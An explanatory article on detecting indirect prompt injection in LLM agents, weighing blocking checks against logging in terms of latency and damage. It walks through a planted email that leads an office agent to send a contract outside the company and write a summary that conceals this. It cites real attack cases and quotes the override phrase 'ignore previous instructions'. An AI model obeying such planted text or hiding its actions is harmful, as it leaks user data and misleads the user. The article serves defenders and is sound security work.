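# Blocking or logging detected prompt injections in LLM agents: latency against damage

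## How injected text reaches an agent through its tools

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading their results and deciding the next step. The tools may search the web, open files, query a database or send email. The text a tool returns, called tool output, goes into the model's input alongside the user's request. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page,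 an email or a database record.

An agent's operator can add a detector, which is a rule, a classifier or a second model that checks text or actions for signs of an injection. Because the detector takes time to run, the operator must either make the agent wait for the result, which also slows harmless work, or let the agent continue and log the result, which gives a successful injection time to take effect.

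### The agent loop

An ordinary program, called the runtime, handles the model's inputs and tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the runtime of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The runtime puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the runtime executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

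For example, an office assistant built this way might have permission to read the mailbox, search the company's files and send mail. Its user asks it to summarise the past week's email. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward a draft contract to an address outside the company. If the attack works, the run goes as follows.

1. The runtime sends the model the user's request, and the model proposes a tool call: fetch all messages from the past seven days.
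2. The runtime executes the call. The mail server returns the messages, the stranger's among them.
3. The runtime appends the messages to the prompt and calls the model again. The model now reads the planted line for the first time.
4. The model proposes a search of the company's files for the contract. The runtime runs the search and appends the result.
5. The model proposes an email to the outside address with the contract attached. The runtime sends it.
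6. The model writes the summary, which need not mention the contract at all.

The attack does no damage until step 5, when the email is sent. At step 4 the contract has only moved from a file into the prompt. A sent email is a side effect, meaning a change outside the model's context, like a deleted file or a payment. Security researchers tend to judge attacks by their side effects. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only once the runtime has carried out the unauthorised action in the outside world. The benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) runs agents in simulated workplaces, and one of its injected tasks, much like the one above, is to send a security code to the attacker's address. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's scoring functions inspect the simulated workplace afterwards, for instance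 to check whether an email was sent.

Zhang and colleagues describe each turn of the loop as two updates, one to the model's context and one to the outside world, which includes the inbox, files and other services. The model chooses an action based on the current context. The runtime then appends the tools' output to the context and updates the state of the outside world according to the action. An injection enters through the context update and does its harm through the update to the world, which may come many turns later. Bolin notes that each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, so an injected line that enters at step 3 is still there at steps 4, 5 and 6. *AgentSys* (2026) identifies this persistence as a critical aspect of the attack.

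The example resembles attacks that have happened. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration of OpenAI's browser agent in which OpenAI's own automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent came across the email during a routine task and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of drafting an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the product against such attacks. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a case outside the laboratory, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which one email made Microsoft Copilot leak files.

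### Why the model does not keep data apart from instructions

Telling a model that the content of emails is never an instruction can fail to stop it from acting on requests in them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simulated email client. The model was told only to summarise emails and not to act on requests found in them. One email, from a colleague named Daniel, asked for a reply confirming receipt, and the model sent one. Daniel was not an attacker and had meant his request for the human recipient, but the model treated it as an instruction to itself.

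Zverev and colleagues also propose a way to measure the failure. They put a short side question, such as what a group of crows is called, once among the model's instructions and once inside the text it is supposed to process. The word "murder" in the output almost certainly means that the model answered the question. The separation score is the share of cases in which the model does not answer the question when it is data, counting only cases in which it does answer when the question is an instruction. A model that joined the two inputs would score zero. None of the models they tested scored high, though those models are now more than two years old.

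Prompt injection works because a language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token, and nothing in that operation distinguishes the user's request from a stranger's email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the weakness.

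Developers label the parts of a prompt with roles, such as system, user and tool, and train models to give the tool role the least authority. The labels have some effect, but models also infer a text's role from its style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical text under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the label's effect. They then put text written in the style of a user under the tool label. In one model, the probe gave that text an 88% probability of being the user's and 9% of being a tool's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Plain injections mostly failed in their tests, succeeding 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one. Ye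 and colleagues suspect that models resist plain injections because they saw similar attacks in training, in which case the resistance may not extend to unfamiliar wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering than like crude commands to override a prompt.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it, even when nobody is attacking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of harmless instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two rules for naming a field. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage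 points. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed an operator's rule less often when it came first in the system message, the position meant to carry the most authority, than when the same words came first in a labelled user message. This was true with reasoning mode on or off. The study did not include the largest commercial models, which may do better. By a keyword count, at most 2.9% of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. This is the more troubling result for an operator, because a user who reads only the summary at step 6 will seldom learn from it that the agent had met a competing instruction.

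Models carry some information about whether text is an instruction or data, but that information does not necessarily determine what they do next. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presented the same command, a small sum, either as a request to execute or as a note to summarise. A probe on the internal states of a small Qwen model distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even after the researchers reversed the formatting cues it might have relied on. Altering the model's state along this distinction in the middle layers, where the distinction was already readable, did not change its choice of tool at all. The same alteration in deeper layers changed 82 to 98% of choices.

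Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representations of data so that they differ from those of instructions from the start, which improves separation scores. Operators who use a model through an API cannot make that change. They can use measures such as delimiters and written warnings, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that these help without creating a hard boundary.

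### Where a detector can act

Since no operator can count on the model to ignore the planted line, detectors work outside it. The loop has three places for one.

The earliest point at which a detector can act is between steps 2 and 3, after the mail server has returned the messages and before the model reads them. A detector here receives the full text of each message and can also receive the sender and the name of the tool that returned it. If it catches the stranger's line, the model never reads it, which prevents every later consequence. But the detector has to classify the text without information about what the model would do with it. An office mailbox contains many requests to forward documents, nearly all of them meant for the human reader. Yu and colleagues argue that, in general, whether to carry out a command depends on its role in the task as well as its wording. A detector that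 also receives the user's request therefore has more useful information than one that receives only the email.

A detector can also run between the model's proposal of a tool call and its execution, at steps 4 and 5. There it can compare the tool's name, the recipient and the attachment with the user's request. A request for a summary, for example, doesn't require outgoing mail. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes automatic checks around tool calls and pauses for a person to approve sensitive ones. Such a check misses harm that involves no suspicious call. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injection can change which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies and how it interprets results it already has. If the stranger's email had contained an instruction to describe an overdue invoice as paid, the false summary would reach the user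 without any outgoing mail to inspect.

The proposed action can also be ambiguous. If the user asked the assistant to summarise the week and answer anything urgent, an outgoing email might serve the user or the stranger, and its recipient and text may not show which. Zhang and colleagues call this a source-attribution problem. Their system removes the suspect passage from the tool output and reruns the step, without real effects, to see whether the model still proposes the same action.

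A detector can also analyze logs after a run has finished, though by then an attack may already have done damage, such as sending a contract outside the company. The logs can cover the whole run, including the prompts, tool outputs, tool calls and their results. Comparing runs across days and users can also show, for example, that the same stranger wrote to forty employees. David C recommends logging enough for this, potentially the model's full input and output along with its tool use, and points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal an early attempt.

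Different kinds of detectors vary in speed and accuracy. Pattern rules search for fixed features or phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on these rules because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

A small trained classifier is a model, usually far smaller than the agent's own, that has learned from labelled examples to tell injections from harmless content. Zhang and colleagues include in their comparisons one built on the language model DeBERTa-v3 and applied to tool output.

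A second language model can act as a judge by reading the text or the proposed action, often with the user's request, and answering a written question about it. OpenAI's guide includes sample code for such a judge, where a separate agent examines a user's request and its answer can stop the main run.

### What to count

Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. Suppose that over some months the company's mailboxes receive 50 planted messages and 10,000 harmless ones, and the detector flags 45 of the planted messages and 100 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it flags, is 90%, and it misses the other five attacks. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it flags, is 1%. Zhang and colleagues instead count the harmless tasks in which the defence wrongly intervenes, and this rate can be much higher for the same detector. If a week's email runs to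 120 messages and the errors are independent, about 70% of harmless tasks that summarise a week's email would trigger at least one false alarm.

A detector delays the user only when its work is on the critical path, the chain of steps that must finish one after another before the user gets the result. In a harmless run of the example, the path consists of the first model call, the fetching of the mail, and the model call that reads the messages and writes the summary. If the assistant fetched the calendar at the same time as the mail, only the slower of the two fetches would be on the path. A detector that holds the messages back until it has checked them is on the path, so its time adds to the user's wait. A check on outgoing mail is on the path only when the model proposes to send some, which never happens in a harmless run. A detector that reads the records afterwards is not on the path.

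At the end of step 2, the messages have arrived and the model could start processing them immediately, but the detector has not yet returned a verdict. The agent can either wait for the verdict or let the model proceed without it.

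## What blocking, running in parallel and logging mean

Software vendors may call a check "blocking" because it runs before the model starts, because the runtime waits for its result, or because a flag from it stops something. Often all three are true of the same check, but a check can also make the user wait without stopping anything, or stop a run without having delayed it. An operator therefore has to choose when a detector starts, what waits for its result, and what happens when it flags something.

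### Three separate choices

In the email example, a detector can start when the messages arrive, when the model proposes a tool call, or after the run. Starting early doesn't protect the agent by itself, because the model may act on the stranger's line before the detector finishes if the runtime passes the messages to both at the same time.

The delay and the last moment at which the detector can prevent harm both depend on which step waits for its verdict. If the next model call waits, the model can't read the messages until the detector has passed them. If only tool execution waits, the model reads the planted line, but the runtime doesn't send an email until that email passes a check. This is an action gate. If only the final answer waits, the detector can protect the user from a false summary but doesn't stop the contract from leaving the company. The runtime can also let every step proceed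 without waiting.

When a detector flags a prompt injection, the system can simply log it, or it can warn the model, replace the suspect text, reject a proposed tool call or stop the run. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software library for building agents on its Claude models, supports all of these through hooks, which are functions that the operator writes and the library calls at set points in the agent's loop. According to Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a hook that runs after a tool call can record the result, add a note to it for the model, or replace it before the model reads it. A hook that runs before a tool call can deny the call. If several hooks run on the same call, a single denial overrides any approvals.

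Replacing the text lets the rest of the task continue. If a notice replaces the stranger's message, the model can still summarise the other messages. The notice needs careful wording because the model reads it as tool output. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* says that Claude may ignore instructions in tool results or flag them as a possible injection. Anthropic recommends factual statements over commands for text that hooks add to the model's context. "A filter removed this message" should therefore work better than "Do not discuss this message".

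A detector can replace a text before the model reads it only if the model waits. Anthropic lets a hook run asynchronously so that the agent continues immediately, but such a hook can no longer block the operation, modify it or add context to it. TrueFoundry, a vendor whose gateway passes applications' requests on to models, handles the same constraint by splitting its checks into two groups. According to TrueFoundry, rules that rewrite the prompt, such as those that remove personal data, run first, and the model request waits for them. The check for prompt injection then starts in the background while the model request is already in progress.

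An operator can make the model call wait for a detector without acting on its flags. In monitor-only mode, the detector reports what it finds and changes nothing, so every user waits and the injected text still reaches the model. An operator might accept this for a short trial, to learn how long the wait will be and how many harmless messages the detector flags, but a permanent setup would delay users as much as blocking does and protect them no better than logging.

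### The email example under three arrangements

In pre-call blocking, the detector starts when the tool output arrives, and the next model call waits for it to finish. If the detector flags the text, the system withholds it from the model or stops the run. In a parallel check, the detector and the model start together, and the system cancels the run or holds back its result if the detector flags the text. In asynchronous logging, also called fire-and-forget, nothing waits for the detector, and a flag is only recorded. The table shows what happens to the office assistant under each method if the detector flags the stranger's message.

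| Moment | Pre-call blocking | Parallel check with cancellation | Asynchronous logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail server returns the messages | The runtime sends them to the detector and holds them back from the model | The runtime sends them to the detector and the model together | The runtime sends them to the model and leaves a copy for the detector |
| The detector is still working | The model waits | The model reads the planted line and may propose the file search, which the runtime executes | The model reads the planted line and proposes the search and then the email; the runtime executes both |
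| The detector flags the message | The runtime replaces the message with a notice, or stops the run | The runtime cancels the run, whatever step it has reached | The detector writes a warning to the log |
| The user's result | A summary without the stranger's message, or an error | An error, or a summary from a new run without the message | A summary that may not mention the contract |
| The contract | Still in the company's files | In the cancelled run's prompt or still in the files; outside the company if the flag came too late | Outside the company |
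| The same task with no attack | The user waits for the detector every time | The user waits only if the detector finishes after the agent and the runtime holds the summary for it | The user doesn't wait |

The parallel check protects the contract only if it stops the run before the harmful call executes. Let D be the time the detector takes after the messages arrive, C the time the runtime needs to cancel the run, and H the time from the model's first reading of the messages to the execution of the harmful call. The check prevents the harm only if D + C is less than H. D + C is also the exposure window, the time from the model's first reading of an injection until a response takes effect.

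Suppose each model call takes three seconds and the file search takes one. The contract then leaves the company seven seconds after the messages arrive. A detector that flags the message within two seconds stops the run before the search. One that takes five seconds is too late to keep the contract out of the prompt but can still prevent the email. One that takes eight seconds flags the message after the runtime has sent the email, and cancelling the run can't recall it. In that case the parallel check has the same effect as a log, except that the user also loses the summary.

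The attacker has some control over H. If the stranger asks for something already in the mailbox, the model needs no file search and can propose the outgoing email in its first reply, after three seconds instead of seven. A faster model also shortens H, so if an operator upgrades the model but not the detector, a parallel check that used to finish in time may finish too late.

A check configured to block a tool call can also fail to do so if its decision arrives too late. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally waits for a hook before it executes a tool call. But an operator's hook script can pass the decision to a background process and exit. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly after the script exits, so a denial that arrives later doesn't block the call.

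The `async` keyword doesn't determine whether a guardrail blocks the agent or runs in parallel with it. The sample guardrail in OpenAI's developer guide is an `async` function in both Python and TypeScript, but a separate setting makes the agent wait for it. The keyword means that a function can pause while other work proceeds. Whether that work includes the model call depends on the code that calls the function.

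"Parallel" can also mean running several checks at the same time to reduce their total running time, as in NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model starts before the checks finish. NVIDIA recommends it for checks that don't depend on one another. Checks that rewrite the input can produce wrong results when run this way, because the outcome depends on which check finishes first.

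### How OpenAI's Agents SDK came to offer both modes

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's library for building agents in Python or JavaScript. OpenAI calls the library's checks "guardrails". An input guardrail is a function that receives the user's request and can trigger a "tripwire", which makes the library raise an error and halt the run.

The library originally ran input guardrails alongside the agent. In March 2025, in the discussion of pull request 394 (a proposed change to the library's code), a maintainer defended this on grounds of latency, since the agent can start on a harmless request without waiting for the guardrail. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* calls this approach "optimistic execution". The runtime proceeds as though the request were harmless and raises an error if the guardrail finds otherwise.

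One user of version 0.1.0 of the Python library reported that the guardrail tripped and the library raised its error as intended, but the trace showed that tools had still run. The user had assumed that a tripped guardrail stops all processing, and noted that this behavior could affect security and cost.

A tool can run despite a parallel guardrail for at least two reasons. Because the agent starts early, the runtime may execute the tool before the guardrail reaches its verdict. The guardrail may also finish in time, but the runtime raises the error without stopping the work already under way. An error in one of several concurrent tasks doesn't necessarily end the others, so the runtime has to cancel them explicitly. The user reported that the tool calls came after the error, which sounds more like a failure to cancel, though a trace alone may not show when each call began. A faster detector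 helps with the first problem but not the second.

In October 2025, pull request 1986 added a setting, `run_in_parallel=False`, that makes the agent wait until the guardrail has finished. The review caught an error in a draft of the change. When an application used streaming, receiving the agent's output piece by piece as the model produced it, the draft ran the first turn of the loop without waiting for the guardrail, despite the setting. A first turn can include a tool call, so the agent could have sent an email before the guardrail finished.

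To test any product's blocking mode, the operator can write a guardrail that waits ten seconds and then always trips, give the agent a harmless tool that records each time it runs, and start the agent with and without streaming. If the tool records a run in either case, the mode doesn't block. Checking the error message isn't enough, because the user of version 0.1.0 received the right error even though blocking had failed.

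Parallel execution is still the default in both versions of the library. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, in the JavaScript documentation, explains that this default minimises latency, but that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail trips. Blocking therefore also saves money on the requests it stops, since the operator doesn't pay for a model call whose result the runtime would discard. The size of the saving depends on how often the guardrail trips. If it almost never does, nearly all the work the model does before the check finishes is useful.

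OpenAI now recommends blocking execution when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and parallel guardrails when lower latency matters more than avoiding speculative work. The accompanying code samples turn parallel execution off, so a developer who copies them gets a blocking guardrail. If a developer writes the same guardrail but omits that setting, it runs in parallel. Ordinary use won't reveal the difference because both versions behave alike on harmless requests.

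### Input guardrails and tool outputs

Neither mode of the input guardrail would have protected the office assistant. The guardrail checks only the input the agent receives at the start of the run, which here is the user's request to summarise the past week's email. That request is harmless, so the guardrail passes it. The stranger's message arrives later, when the mail server returns the emails, and the guardrail doesn't run again. It would have checked the message only if the application had fetched the mail itself and included it in the initial input.

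Input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the office assistant passed the mail search to a second agent, that agent's own input guardrails wouldn't run. An output guardrail might catch a false statement in the summary, but it runs only after the runtime has sent the contract.

The library also has separate guardrails for tools. A developer attaches one to an individual tool, and it runs every time the agent calls that tool. One kind runs before the tool executes and can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message instead, or stop the run with an error. On the assistant's mail-sending tool, it could reject the email to the outside address. The other kind runs after the tool executes and can allow the output, replace it, or stop the run with an error. On the mail-fetching tool, it could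 remove the stranger's line before the model reads it. Pre-call blocking of injections requires a check at this point, between the tool's result and the next model call.

OpenAI's tool guardrails apply to function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't apply to hosted tools, which run on OpenAI's servers, or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files.

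This gap makes it harder to defend against injections, because these tools can bring in a great deal of text from strangers. An agent that operates a computer can see any web page, and a shell command can print any file the agent can reach. The gap is less of a problem for the office assistant if the company wrote its mail tools itself. To check web pages in the same way, a company can write its own function to fetch them and attach a guardrail to it, but it would then have to build and maintain what the built-in tool would have provided. OpenAI advises developers who need a check around every custom tool call to put it next to the tool that creates the side effect, and not to rely only on the guardrails of the agent as a whole.

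OpenAI also publishes a separate library, Guardrails, which includes a check for prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Prompt injection detection*, the check runs before a tool call executes and again after the tool returns its output. In the document's example of a blocked call, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and the model proposes a weather lookup and a transfer of $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The guardrail trips because the transfer is unrelated to the request. By default this raises an error, but developers can suppress the error and handle the violation in their own code. If that code only logs the violation, the check no longer blocks anything.

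### Anthropic's advice to screen tool outputs

Anthropic's procedure for developers to screen tool outputs amounts to pre-call blocking. The application runs the tool and passes the raw output to a small, fast model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify. The application returns the output to the main model only if the classifier reports no injection attempt. Anthropic recommends forcing the classifier's answer into a fixed format so that the application can read a definite value instead of interpreting a sentence.

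Anthropic's heading for this advice refers to screening outputs before Claude "acts on" them, but the procedure is stricter. It withholds a flagged output from the model entirely, so the output can't affect the model's actions or summaries. The same page also advises regularly analysing the agent's outputs for signs of successful injections, in order to improve the prompts and filters. Logging there supplements screening and can reveal attacks that the classifier missed.

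The procedure doesn't specify how much text to remove when the classifier reports an injection. The assistant's mail tool returns a whole week's messages at once. If the application withholds the entire result after any report, the user loses the whole summary to a single planted email or false alarm, and most harmless weeks would produce a false alarm at the error rate assumed earlier. Checking each message separately lets the application withhold only the flagged ones, but it requires 120 verdicts instead of one. These checks can run at the same time, but the model still has to wait for the slowest (the measured delays are in "What a blocking check adds to response time").

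### Amazon Bedrock's modes

Amazon Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies, and Bedrock Guardrails is its set of filters. Guardrails has settings called synchronous, asynchronous and detect, which are similar to the policies in the table above but don't match them exactly.

The synchronous and asynchronous settings apply to streaming, where the user receives a model's response in chunks. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds back one or more chunks until the filters have scanned them, which adds some latency. In asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk as soon as it is available while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds inappropriate content, the service blocks the chunks that follow, but the user may already have read the earlier ones.

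Bedrock's asynchronous mode is a parallel check rather than logging alone, because a finding still cuts off the rest of the response. The mode can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a name with a label, because the service can't alter text it has already delivered.

Both modes apply only to the model's response to the user, so neither determines whether a tool output waits for a check before it reaches the model. An operator who chose synchronous mode and saw slower responses could wrongly conclude that Bedrock was holding the week's email for a check before the model read it, when the delay came from scanning the model's summary.

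According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, an operator can have the filters block content, mask sensitive information, or only report what they find. In the last option, called detect mode, the service returns a trace that shows, for example, that a filter detected violent content with low confidence and took no action. AWS recommends this mode for testing filter settings on real traffic before enforcing them. Detect mode does not necessarily reduce latency, because the user still has to wait if the application waits for the trace before continuing.

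In June 2026 AWS added InvokeGuardrailChecks, a detect-only interface intended for use at any step of an agent's loop. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the operator's code chooses which checks to run in each request, and prompt injection is available as a separate check. The service returns numerical scores for severity and confidence, and the operator's code decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. If the office assistant's runtime holds messages until the score arrives and withholds any above a threshold, the result is pre-call blocking. If it forwards messages immediately and stores the score, the result is asynchronous logging. The operator also sets the threshold, so two companies using the same detector can have different false positive rates and recall.

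Blocking checks can also go around tools, as AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes. In it, Stephan Traub warns that filtering only model calls leaves gaps, because an agent can run a tool with unchecked parameters and take in external data without validation. He addresses this with hooks in Strands, another library for building agents. A hook before the tool call sends the parameters to Bedrock's filters and cancels the call if the filters flag them. A hook after the call sends the tool's result to the filters and, if it is flagged, replaces it with the error message "Content blocked by safety guardrail." Operators can attach strict filters to a web search tool and different ones to a customer database, and can add quick fixed rules to keep latency low.

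Traub's sample code replaces the whole result if the filters flag any part of it, so one flagged message would make the assistant lose the entire week's mail unless its tool fetched messages one at a time. The code also checks tool results against the guardrail's output policies, which are meant for text leaving a model, even though tool results are about to enter one. Before relying on the hook against injections, an operator would have to confirm that those policies check for them. A filter that checks only for insults and personal data would delay the stranger's email and then pass it to the model unchanged.

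## What a blocking check adds to response time

A hook that checks each tool result before the model reads it makes the agent wait once per result, and over a run those waits add up. Call one pass through the agent loop a step. In step i, the model takes Mᵢ seconds to reply, the tool it requests takes Tᵢ seconds to return its output, and the detector takes Dᵢ seconds to check that output. If each of them starts only when the one before it has finished, the response time R of a run of n steps is

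R = (M₁ + T₁ + D₁) + (M₂ + T₂ + D₂) + … + (Mₙ + Tₙ + Dₙ)

In the last step the model writes its final message instead of calling a tool, so Tₙ and Dₙ are zero. Blocking therefore adds the detector's total time, which is the number of tool outputs multiplied by the average time per check.

A harmless run of the office assistant has one tool output, the week's email. If each of the two model calls takes three seconds, as before, and the mail server takes one, the summary arrives after seven seconds. A detector that takes 1.5 seconds raises that to 8.5 seconds. An agent that reads twenty web pages one after another would wait for the same detector twenty times.

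*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives an example of the same calculation for a workflow in which six agents exchange messages. Signing a message takes 3 milliseconds (ms) and filtering it takes 12 ms, so 15 messages add 225 ms to a workflow that otherwise takes 4.8 seconds, an increase of 4.7%. The system also runs an anomaly detector, which adds no delay because it runs asynchronously.

Adding up the time each check takes can overstate the wait when a model requests several tools in one step, because the runtime can check their outputs at the same time.

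Harmless outputs take as much checking as planted ones, because the detector has to read a message to tell whether it is harmless. The mailboxes in the earlier example received 10,050 messages, of which 50 were planted. A detector that spent 1.5 seconds on each message would take a little over four hours, all but 75 seconds of it on harmless mail.

Operators should be wary of delays measured only during attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) compares the running times of many defences on AgentDojo tasks under attack. Filters built on small classifiers took about as long as an agent with no defence, and some took less because the filtered agent had less to process, a saving that doesn't occur in harmless runs.

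### Measured delays

Published delays range from about a millisecond for one email to about 21 seconds for one task. The fastest checks are small classifiers that give a score and write no text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents one called DeFuse, which divides an email into short windows, converts each window into numbers and scores it with a single dot product. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for chatbots that answer questions from a store of documents, with separate layers to screen the user's question, the retrieved passages and the chatbot's answer. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports the speed of BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector with 0.8 billion parameters that scans web pages for browser agents.

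Slower checks have a language model write out its verdict. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. They timed it alongside LlamaGuard-3-8B, a Meta model that labels content safe or unsafe, on 277 steps from 50 tasks. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also uses a language model to judge proposed actions. The timings of these three action gates indicate how long such a model needs for a verdict, but nobody timed them on tool outputs. OpenAI's prompt injection check covers tool outputs as well as proposed actions.

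The slowest checks rerun parts of the agent. Zhang and colleagues' AgentSentry (unrelated to Agent-Sentry) does this each time a tool returns output.

| Check | Source | What it examined | Added time | Hardware | Left out of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFuse | *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Emails of 100 to 500 words | 0.90 to 2.89 ms per email (mean) | 16-core Apple laptop, no GPU | The agent's model and tools |
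| Layered filter, retrieved-text layer only | Ahmed and colleagues | Three retrieved passages per question | 11.5 ms (median) | One A100 GPU | The chatbot's model |
| Layered filter, all layers | Ahmed and colleagues | Question, retrieved passages and answer | 61.2 ms (median), 97.4 ms (95th percentile) | One A100 GPU | The chatbot's model |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Web pages | 81 to 213 ms per page, depending on the format | One GPU | Fetching the page; the agent's model |
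| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Chen, Hu and Wang | Proposed actions | 0.15 s per step | One A40 GPU | The agent's own step, 3.75 s |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | *Agent-Sentry* | Proposed actions | 1.2 s per judged action (mean) | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | The agent's own steps |
| OpenAI's check with gpt-4.1-mini | OpenAI | Tool calls and tool outputs | 1,481 ms (median), 2,563 ms (95th percentile) | Not stated | The agent's model and tools |
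| Safety Sentry | Chen, Hu and Wang | Proposed actions | 1.57 s per step | One A40 GPU | The agent's own step, 3.75 s |
| AgentSentry | Zhang and colleagues | Tool outputs and the actions that follow them | 20.9 s per task (from 17.09 to 37.95 s, mean) | Remote model, Qwen3-Max | Nothing; the figure covers the whole task |

The figures use different units. An operator can multiply the time per email, page or step by the number of items in a run to estimate the total delay, but AgentSentry's 20.9 seconds already covers every tool output in an average task. The detectors also differ in accuracy, so the fastest isn't necessarily the best choice ("When the detector is wrong or too slow" covers their errors).

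The layered filter's 61.2 ms overestimates the delay for one tool output, because most of it goes to checking the user's question and the chatbot's answer, which an agent would need to do only once per run. The layer that handles retrieved text takes 11.5 ms, with 9.7 ms to scan the passages and 1.8 ms to assemble the prompt. It scans three passages at a time for known patterns, so a long web page would probably take longer.

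The filter's 95th percentile of 97.4 ms is the sum of its components' 95th percentiles. If the components slow down independently of one another, they will rarely all be slow for the same question, and the filter's true 95th percentile will be lower.

### Twenty tool outputs in a row

Suppose an agent reads 20 tool outputs one after another, and each step takes 3.75 seconds, as GPT-5.5's did in Chen, Hu and Wang's test. Without checks, the 20 steps take 75 seconds. Running the whole layered filter on every output adds 20 × 61.2 ms, or about 1.2 seconds. Running only the retrieved-text layer on every output, and the other layers once, adds about 0.3 seconds.

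OpenAI's check with gpt-4.1-mini takes 1,481 ms. If it runs only on tool outputs, it adds about 30 seconds to a task with 20 tool calls, so the user waits 105 seconds instead of 75. If it also runs before each tool call, the 40 checks add about a minute.

These totals multiply medians, but the total of many delays depends on their mean. The mean is probably higher than the median, because a check can take several seconds longer than the median but not several seconds less. The 30-second estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

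An agent run with many checks is likely to include a slow one. One in twenty of OpenAI's checks takes longer than 2,563 ms. If the delays are independent, a run with 20 checks has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making the user wait longer than that for at least one check.

Delays on a shared service may not be independent, since heavy load can slow many requests at once. Slow checks would then be concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where either all the checks in a run are slow or none are, 5% of users would wait more than 51 seconds for the detector alone. Figures for single checks don't show which pattern a service follows, so an operator has to time complete runs.

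If the office assistant checks each of the week's 120 messages separately, DeFuse could check them one after another in a total of 0.1 to 0.35 seconds, assuming each is 100 to 500 words long. OpenAI's check would take about three minutes. If the runtime sent all 120 messages to OpenAI's check at once and the service didn't slow down, the user would wait only for the slowest check. But the chance that at least one of 120 independent checks exceeds the 95th percentile is 99.8%, so almost every summary would still be delayed by more than 2.5 seconds.

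An operator can reduce the average delay by using a slow check only where a fast one is uncertain. *Agent-Sentry* describes a system that first runs quick checks on each proposed action and calls a language-model judge for only 3.1% of decisions. The quick checks take less than 0.01 seconds per run in total. An average run contains two actions that need a decision. Sending both to the judge would add 2.4 seconds, but the system adds only 0.073 seconds on average.

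Individual runs would vary widely around that average. If a quick filter sent 3.1% of tool outputs to a judge, each independently of the others, 53% of runs with 20 outputs would never need the judge. The other 47% would wait for it at least once, for a second or more each time. The share sent to the judge might also be higher for tool outputs than for actions, since free text such as an email gives quick checks less evidence to use.

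### What makes a check slow

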